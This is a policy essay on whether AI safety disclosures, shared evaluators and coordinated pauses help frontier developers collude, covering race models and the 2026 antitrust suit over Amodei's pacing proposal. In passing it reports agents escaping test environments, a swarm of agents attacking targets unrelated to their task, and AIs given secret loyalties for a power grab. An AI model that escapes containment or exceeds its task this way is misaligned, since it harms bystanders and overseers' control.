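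METR has rules against most such leaks. Under the policy it described in February (METR, 2026), only researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". They work on a private copy of METR's software that other staff cannot open. Staff may not comment on developers on the basis of confidential information. The policy gives the example of saying that no developer is close to being able to do a certain task. In a market of three, that remark would reassure each developer that neither of the others had pulled ahead.

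The policy also covers less obvious leaks. An evaluator that denies having access to one model may reveal which others it has, and a bet on a public prediction market can also leak information. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. But METR's summary contains no rule against one researcher evaluating two competing developers in turn, and that researcher cannot forget what they learned at the first company when deciding what to ask the second.

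Confidential information kept in one place also attracts thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A rival that received stolen plans would probably use them to compete, so theft is more a security risk than a collusion risk.

The developers' contracts also help protect confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo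 may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These contracts let a developer keep secrets but don't require it to. Two developers that wanted to reassure each other could let the evaluator publish that their next training runs would be small. The contracts therefore protect competing companies well against leaks, but do little to stop companies that would rather not compete from sharing their plans.

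Ownership is another possible channel. Anthropic took part in a funding round for Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Unless Anthropic has since sold its stake, one developer owns part of a company with access to another's models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has an independence standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are assessing, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A small stake gives Anthropic no right to see Goodfire's confidential work, but a standard that relies on disclosure would do little to stop a developer with a large stake from gaining access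 to such work.

Accenture poses a different risk because it also helps other businesses buy and install AI. A firm in that position may know what several developers charge large customers, information that safety reports leave out.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. If these evaluators could prove to the public that every developer was keeping to a slower pace, they could also prove it to the developers. This would remove the doubt about who had cheated that otherwise makes collusion fragile.

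### Meetings about safety

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. These meetings may aid collusion more than any written report does, since the students at Exeter found it far easier to settle on a high price once they could talk. None of the accord's four layers of control limits what executives may discuss.

Developers already have another place to exchange information: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the public knows very little about how the arrangement works.

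Felstead favours more collaboration of this kind. He argues that developers could usefully share information about incidents, alignment methods and ways of measuring danger, among other things, and still compete on their products. This is plausible for most of what he lists. If one company tells another how a customer tricked its model into helping with a cyberattack, the second can fix the same weakness without learning anything about the first company's next release. Telling each other which dangerous abilities future models are likely to have, and when, would be much closer to exchanging production plans.

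### Why the effect may be small

A rival can test a new model within hours of its launch, whatever the law requires. Public disclosures under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code therefore add little to what competitors would soon discover anyway. This is a strong argument that published release reports do not make collusion easier, but it does not apply to training plans or models in internal use, which rivals cannot test.

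Safety reports also concern hazards rather than sales. An incident report may describe how a model escaped from a test environment without mentioning customers. But hazards and commercial value are partly related. A model that finds security flaws better than its predecessor is probably better at ordinary programming, and one that speeds up AI research is valuable to its developer even if it is never sold. A rival would learn a good deal about a future product from a detailed hazard report on an unreleased model.

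Disclosure can also make the market more competitive. A hospital choosing between two developers can ask why one of them tested for a danger and the other did not. A small company can copy published safety methods instead of inventing its own, which lowers the cost of qualifying for a licence. A cap would lose part of this benefit, because a newcomer that learned how to meet the standard still couldn't enter, though foreign and open-weight developers could still use the methods.

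Developers' behaviour suggests that they were not using safety reports to collude in 2026. Anthropic calls its computing and training information commercially sensitive and gives this as one reason for relying on evaluators instead of publishing everything. A company that was holding back and wanted its rivals to do the same would have reason to show them that it was holding back. Anthropic instead removed evidence because it feared that its rivals would use it to speed up, as a company would if it expected them to compete.

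Firms that learn of a rival's success can also try to imitate it. In an experiment by Huck and colleagues, students competed harder when they saw which firm earned the most. A report that AI has nearly doubled the speed of one developer's research could likewise lead the others to compete harder, which would be good for rivalry but might be bad for safety.

No study appears to have measured whether safety reports affect competition among AI developers. The price disclosures in Denmark and Chile raised prices, which suggests that official publication can weaken competition in markets with few sellers. But those disclosures covered what the firms were competing on. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a public register of planned training runs, which no existing law requires.

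### Delay, aggregation, confidential filing and separate teams

Delaying publication is the simplest remedy. In the worked example, three developers can no longer collude once the lag exceeds 6.1 months, and two can no longer collude once it exceeds 10.4 months. A government could receive a training plan immediately and publish it a year later, although no one knows how long the delay would need to be in practice. Most facts could be published almost as safely when the model is released, because rivals can see the model then anyway.

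Some publication delays already exist for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what its assessors find before they publish. A few weeks for repairs would make little difference to collusion, but a longer delay could keep the public from learning about a current danger. For example, people might find out a year late that a model in use inside a company had tried to escape its controls. Transluce's terms raise the same problem, since they ban publishing results about internal-only models, which hides those results from the public as well as from rivals.

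Aggregation does little to hide individual figures in a small market, because each developer can subtract its own from the total. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of critical incidents without naming the developers. Working out rivals' incidents from this summary would do little to help developers collude. A published total for planned training runs would help them much more, because developers that saw a low total would know that no rival was racing ahead.

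Filing only with the regulator keeps the most sensitive facts from rivals and lets officials act at once. Its main drawback is that outsiders cannot check the officials' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control over AI is still too immature for outsiders to verify developers' claims in a standard way, and that safety standards cannot develop from judgements whose evidence is secret. This is a serious objection to filing everything in confidence, but a weaker one to filing only plans in confidence, because researchers can learn how to measure a danger from last year's models without knowing when next year's will appear.

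The law could therefore require developers to publish test results, incidents and safeguards for released models, but to give forecasts, training schedules and details of unreleased models only to the regulator and the evaluator. The regulator could make an exception if an unreleased model endangered the public. Developers would otherwise have to keep their plans confidential, because a developer free to publish its plans could use them to signal restraint to rivals. Under the European code, developers already send their forecasts to the AI Office, but a rule against preparing them with other developers would reduce the risk of collusion.

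Separate evaluation teams would reduce the risk from a common evaluator. METR already limits information about each project to the people working on it, and could extend this by barring staff who have seen one developer's unreleased models from working on another's for about a year. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A rule barring any competing developer from holding a significant stake in an evaluator would close the gap that Bak-Coleman describes.

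Complete separation would also have drawbacks, because an evaluator that has seen several developers' safeguards can recognise when one company's are unusually weak, and few organisations have the expertise to evaluate them at all. METR could keep much of the benefit of comparison if separate teams examined unreleased models and a shared team compared released ones. If it found an urgent danger that affected several companies, it could warn the regulator, which could alert each developer without identifying the source.

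The confidential reports could also help a government detect collusion. A competition authority that saw every licensed developer's training plans could check whether they had all cut spending at the same time. It would have to rule out a chip shortage or a shared safety problem before concluding that they had colluded.

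## Why fewer developers might be safer

If licensed developers' plans showed that all of them were racing as hard as they could, a competition authority would have no objection, but a safety regulator might be alarmed. Rivalry brings customers lower prices and better models, but it leaves developers less time to prevent accidents, and an accident with a very capable AI could also hurt people who never bought one. The number of licences that protects customers may therefore be larger than the number that keeps accidents unlikely.

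### A race with a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this worry. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

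A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with e = 1 regards losing as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, so if µ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins one race in n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the races it would have won anyway, it adds x to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of x/n. The gain and the cost balance when

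s = µ/(e × n),

so doubling the number of teams halves each team's safety. If the right-hand side is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, also capped at 1. The table gives the probability of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2.

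| Teams | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The inputs are arbitrary, so only the comparisons are useful. A third team adds 11 to 33 percentage points of risk, while a fifth adds only 6 to 10. Laboratory markets also changed most between two and four firms. A cap on developers would therefore reduce risk the most at the same small numbers where it would harm customers the most.

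Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

### Why seeing rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other. If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and e is 1, the weaker team regards losing as no better than a disaster. It would therefore give up all its precautions for a chance of winning, which would raise its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team can't keep its safety above 0.3, and at that level the probability of disaster is 70%. With two teams and µ at 10, making capabilities public raises the probability of disaster from 1.3% to 9.7%, because even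 strong teams take risks when a rival is close behind.

In the theory of tacit collusion, firms find restraint easier when they can see their rivals. One reason the race differs is that it has a single prize. A firm that expects to sell for years holds back because its rivals could take away its later profits. The racing teams choose their precautions only once and have no profits to lose after the race, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero in the earlier formulas.

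The two theories also concern different information. The teams in Armstrong's model learn how capable their rivals are, while petrol stations learn what their rivals have just done. A developer that finds a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, but if it can confirm that the rival has kept to a slower pace, it has a reason to do the same.

Luck can reverse the result even in a race with one prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a dangerous military technology. A state with a performance lead of k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive small leads are. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 95% of the time if m is 30. Once capabilities are public, states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically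 if they discover they are close. The paper finds that the first effect outweighs the second unless m is high, so public information is usually safer than private.

Small leads have not been decisive in AI so far, but they could become so if models began to speed up their own improvement.

In other models, firms can respond to each other during the race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until each stops for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a level of technology that neither will pass. This argument also works with more than two firms. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Faster detection isn't always better, though. A firm that doubts its rival is rational may prefer to wait for proof that the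 rival has stopped, and faster detection makes waiting more attractive.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible rate for capability, and disaster becomes possible once capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. If the hazard of disaster is constant, firms cannot sustain permanent pacing when that hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b). Between that level and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)a, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not. For example, if g is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

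Hidden progress matters in the middle range. If safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, a firm that secretly races for a year while its rival keeps pace with safety gains a lead of half a year of full-speed progress, and keeps it after the rival finds out. Pacing, like restraint on price, therefore lasts only if rivals detect racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could speed up detection.

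Even a safety warning can reveal that a developer is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. This alerted defenders to flaws they needed to fix, but it also revealed to rivals that such a model existed. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, shows how a warning like this can confirm the danger and still lead a rival to speed up. As a result, developers with the most valuable leads keep quiet more often. But if a developer gains from warning only by reducing the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when that does more good than harm. Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

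### How much danger each developer adds

Recent models mostly support the 2013 result that more developers make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms that must each choose between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. Once enough firms take part, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster would harm a firm just as much if it dropped out.

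Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Extra resources reduce risk when few firms are competing but increase it when many are.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of each developer. He models the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Reaching the end of this period sooner improves a developer's chance of a commercial prize, but going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

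A developer accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

nr + k(n − 1)p,

where n is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with n because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Gan sets r at 0.25% and k at 0.075, and makes the prize worth three times what each developer keeps whoever wins.

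| Developers | Hazard cut needed per month of delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common speed rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 75% risk for three developers, taking the figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If he assumes 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 4%. He derives the risks for two and four developers from the model, so they depend on its assumptions. In another version, each new developer adds its own full hazard instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Developers then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five.

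Removing a developer in this model also removes its chips. Under a real licence cap, the remaining developers would probably buy those chips and could go faster, so the table may overstate the benefit of a small cap. The cap also looks weak compared with the other policies in the model. Raising the share of computing spent on safety from 5% to 25% at all three developers lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, about as much as removing one of them. A common rule on speed lowers the risk far more than either, and it works as well with four developers as with two.

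Sharing research findings would also slow the race. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may wait too long to deploy when each hopes to learn from the others' experiments. But when being first is an advantage, they can deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

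Experiments add little so far. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a participant's position in the race and to the opponent's behaviour, but these analyses were not planned in advance, and the experiment did not vary the competitive structure. The result also seems at odds with Emery-Xu and colleagues' prediction that competitors ease off when they are far apart, unless the race was too short for anyone to fall very far behind.

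### One Western project or several

These models leave out theft and coups, and most leave out foreign rivals. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider all three in Forethought's comparison of a single Western AGI project with several. They expect a single project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it could still race each other and regulation could also limit racing between several projects.

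The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which could allow it to proceed more slowly later. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a larger bureaucracy might slow American development. If Washington had justified the merger as a way to beat China, a pause might also be harder to defend at the critical moment.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, and more money and government help to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think that model weights would be harder to steal but that the motive to steal them would be stronger. A merger might do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. They add that a government could also secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves.

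They tentatively oppose a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would work closely with the government and have no Western competitor with similar technology. Someone inside could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty to one person or group, because few outsiders would have the skill to discover it. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize power permanently.

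Their verdict depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, while Gan's two cases start from a 25% and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepted Gan's higher figure could agree with everything they say about coups and still prefer fewer developers. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

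A proposal in the online discussion of their paper would set the number of developers separately for safety and for customers' benefit. A single project would do all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, and test the results for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project could not sell to the public or lobby politicians, and no Western rival could race it to train a bigger model.

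Like the French companies that rented capacity from the mobile networks, the sellers could not push prices below what the project charged them, so a regulator would have to set that charge. Sharing a main supplier and selling similar products would also make it easier for them to collude tacitly, although a government could license many more sellers than frontier developers. The boundary between the two stages would also be hard to draw, because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. If the sellers could do that work, they could still race each other to dangerous capabilities, but without it they would have little to compete on except price and design.

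### The race to the top

Amodei and others reply that rivalry can also produce a race to the top, in which companies expose each other's faults and copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers.

The race models leave most of this out. Armstrong's teams gain no speed or customers from being safe, and Gan's developers earn nothing from customers during the race. Changing that assumption can matter more than changing the number of teams. Suppose that safer teams attract better researchers, which offsets half the speed lost to precautions. A team's score is then c − s/2, and when nobody knows any capabilities, the safety level doubles to 2µ/(e × n). With e at 1 and µ at 2, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to zero for four teams and from 67% to 33% for six.

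There is little evidence that safety benefits companies this much. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in embedding outside evaluators but gave them narrower access, so a company can copy only part of a practice. The order of these events fits Amodei's account, but governments and evaluators were asking for the same measures.

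The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence these work in the long run is limited. It also warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first.

There is less evidence that rivals expose each other's failures. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published what they found, which shows that competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models. But the two companies had agreed to do this, so the exercise gives little evidence of whether a company would publicise a fault its rival wanted to hide.

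One developer's caution can also spread when it doesn't improve that developer's reputation, because its rivals have less to fear from going slowly. In Gan's model with n developers, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down too only if the ratio of the prize to what each developer keeps regardless of who wins is greater than n(n − 2). This threshold rises from 0 for two developers to 3 for three and 8 for four, so leading by example should work best in a very small group.

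Exposing failures may require more developers. Two developers that had learned not to undercut each other on price could also learn not to publicise each other's accidents, since each would expect the other to retaliate. A third developer outside that understanding, or a foreign one trying to win customers, would have less reason to stay silent.

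## When developers slow down together

A developer may want to delay a dangerous model but refuse to wait unless its rivals do too, because they would otherwise take its customers. The owners of the two petrol stations reasoned in the same way about their prices. Developers that slow down together can therefore look just like colluding firms to an outsider.

Suppose a six-month delay costs a developer $50 million in postponed sales, plus $300 million in lost customers if its rivals don't delay too. A cautious developer uses the delay to fix flaws, which cuts its expected accident costs by $100 million. A colluding developer does no extra safety work and saves $100 million on research and chips. The table adds up these invented figures, in millions of dollars.

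| | Cautious developer | Colluding developer |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed sales | −50 | −50 |
| Lower accident costs | +100 | 0 |
| Lower spending | 0 | +100 |
| Total if every developer delays | +50 | +50 |
| Total if it delays alone | −250 | −250 |

The cautious developer and the colluding one both delay only if the others do, and in both cases customers wait six months for a better model. But only the cautious developer uses the delay to fix flaws that would have harmed people. An American court first asks whether the developers agreed to wait, rather than whether the delay protected anyone.

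### Agreement and parallel conduct in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Firms that only watch and imitate each other have made no agreement, so tacit collusion does not violate Section 1. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

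In that case, Liggett, a small cigarette manufacturer, accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes below cost to make Liggett raise its prices. Brown & Williamson had little more than a tenth of the market, so it could recover its losses only if the other manufacturers later joined it in keeping prices high without an agreement. The Court found no reasonable prospect of that, partly because the firms would have had to rely on "uncertain and ambiguous signals". Like the economists, the Court doubted that firms can easily start colluding without talking.

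Parallel conduct alone is not even enough to keep a lawsuit going. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons not to expand. Plaintiffs need further facts that point to an agreement, such as private meetings or conduct that would have hurt each firm unless the others did the same. But such conduct is weak evidence in a small industry, where every firm considers its rivals' reactions anyway. Relying on it would also cast suspicion on the cautious developer, which would lose $250 million by waiting alone.

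An agreement need not be written down or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose a minimum ticket price on cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely did as he asked. The Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another, because each changed its terms knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

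How a court treats an agreement depends on its type. Courts examine most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two petrol companies set up a joint laboratory to test storage tanks for leaks, a judge would ask what the laboratory achieved and whether it raised prices. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. If the same two companies agreed to close half their pumps, the judge would not consider their reasons.

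Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for this rule. In that case, however, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot compete without some common rules, though it still struck down the limits on televised college football. AI developers can build their models without common rules about pace, so they could not easily claim the same treatment.

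Safety is a poor defence under either standard. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse and more dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not claim in court to be an exception.

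Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from engineering. Because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who have bought nothing, a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that began only after a failed safety test. The argument has some force, since a client who hires a careless engineer chose that engineer. But a bridge collapse can also harm people who did not commission the bridge, and the court still struck down the engineers' rule.

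### Who calls a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops work on it. The others hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet a safety threshold set in advance. Felstead examined several versions of the scheme in his 2025 paper on safety collaboration and again in June 2026. The table is based on his account.

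| Version | Who decides on the pause | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Auditor-run | One auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Moderate |
| Formal agreement | The developers together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Statute | Congress | Little, because compliance with a law is not a conspiracy |

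The auditor-run version is safer than a formal agreement because no developer promises anything to a rival. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, so the separate contracts together have much the same effect as a joint restriction. Developers could reduce the risk by letting the auditor stop only the company whose model had failed. That would resemble ordinary product certification, but it would give up the coordination that makes the scheme attractive.

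According to Felstead, the parts of a pause that make it effective also make it legally dangerous. Developers need to commit to the pause, notify each other, check compliance and impose consequences on anyone who cheats. Each of those steps would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The steps also resemble the conditions for successful collusion that the court set out in Airtours, because a cartel and a safety pause both have to stop members from profiting at the others' expense.

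A promise by one company can raise the same problem. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a decision to stop competing might be purely unilateral. Assistance, however, would need the other project's consent, and OpenAI says it would work out the details case by case. This could turn the promise into an agreement to limit output. It is unclear whether OpenAI will ever have to honour the clause, because the charter does not define which projects would qualify.

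Even a developer that expected to win in court might avoid a joint pause, because successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 a month less to ten million subscribers, they would lose $240 million in a year and receive $720 million if they won. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal authorities decide. Felstead argues that such risks discourage even cooperation that is probably lawful, such as testing each other's unreleased models.

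### The events of 2026

In the spring, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council described the industry as competitive, saying that there were at least five frontier developers and that one overtook another on some test every week (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

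By late June, the Anthropic Institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its successor by itself. The Institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead points out that this was unusual because a market leader was offering to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did too. The Institute asked for pauses in several countries and for clear rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge.

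In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei described some forms of the coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

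The heads of three rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all publicly supported the proposals on the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

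Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could shield them from newcomers, and an exemption would let them stop competing with each other. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

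Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the products' developers in federal court in northern California on September 18, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the essay and the replies formed an agreement to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs think the coordination began to form months before September. The court does not appear to have issued any ruling in the case by early December.

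The White House did not welcome the companies' request either. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy" to limit the technology. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means trying to keep competitors out, which was also Ferguson's concern. Law360 calls the exemption broad, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one.

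OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own work. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a closed test environment. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next model. Amodei described Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and said the company hoped to formalise them over time. He also proposed legislation to limit how fast AI improves AI and to regulate the pace of frontier development.

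### Did the companies agree to slow down?

The plaintiffs' best argument resembles the one that won *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei's invitation was public, each rival knew that the others had seen it, and three of them answered within a day. The plaintiffs can also cite his statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since a cartel offers its members the same protection from competitors.

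The film distributors, however, received specific terms and then changed their contracts. Amodei's rivals had no date, training budget or rate of progress to accept, and supporting a proposal in general terms falls short of promising to carry it out. He also presented joint limits as needing the government's support, which would be odd if he were concluding a bargain with his rivals, whether secret or open. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if they would profit from it, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such requests.

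The suit came six days after the essay, too soon for a slowdown to have affected the models subscribers were using. A prosecutor would not need to show such an effect, because the Sherman Act forbids the agreement itself. But private plaintiffs have to show that the agreement injured them or, if they want only a court order against it, that it threatens to injure them. To calculate damages, they would also need to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the alleged agreement.

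This assessment could change if evidence showed that the companies had privately discussed, before September, how long to delay their next models. Their public replies would then look like the announcement of a bargain they had already made. The plaintiffs' lawyers could request records of any such discussions if the judge let the case proceed.

An invitation to collude can also break the law even if no one accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told stock analysts on a conference call the prices at which Valassis would stop undercutting its rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can challenge under its own statute without proving acceptance. Amodei's essay differs because it names no prices and asks the authorities for permission. But a chief executive who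 publicly offered to delay a model for as long as two named rivals delayed theirs would be much closer to the Valassis case.

The evidence for tacit collusion is weaker still. Tacit collusion would require several developers to hold back because each feared the others' response, and public statements in September do not show that any of them held back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, and no developer paused. A company risks little by expressing support for a slowdown, especially when it expects the government to reject the idea.

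OpenAI's pauses had an obvious cause, which was that its agents had escaped. If other developers had slowed down at the same time, the escapes might explain that too, just as every airline might inspect its aircraft after one company's crash. Anthropic's delay is best understood as an independent decision that was also meant to influence others. Amodei wants legislation to bind his rivals, but firms that were already colluding tacitly wouldn't need it.

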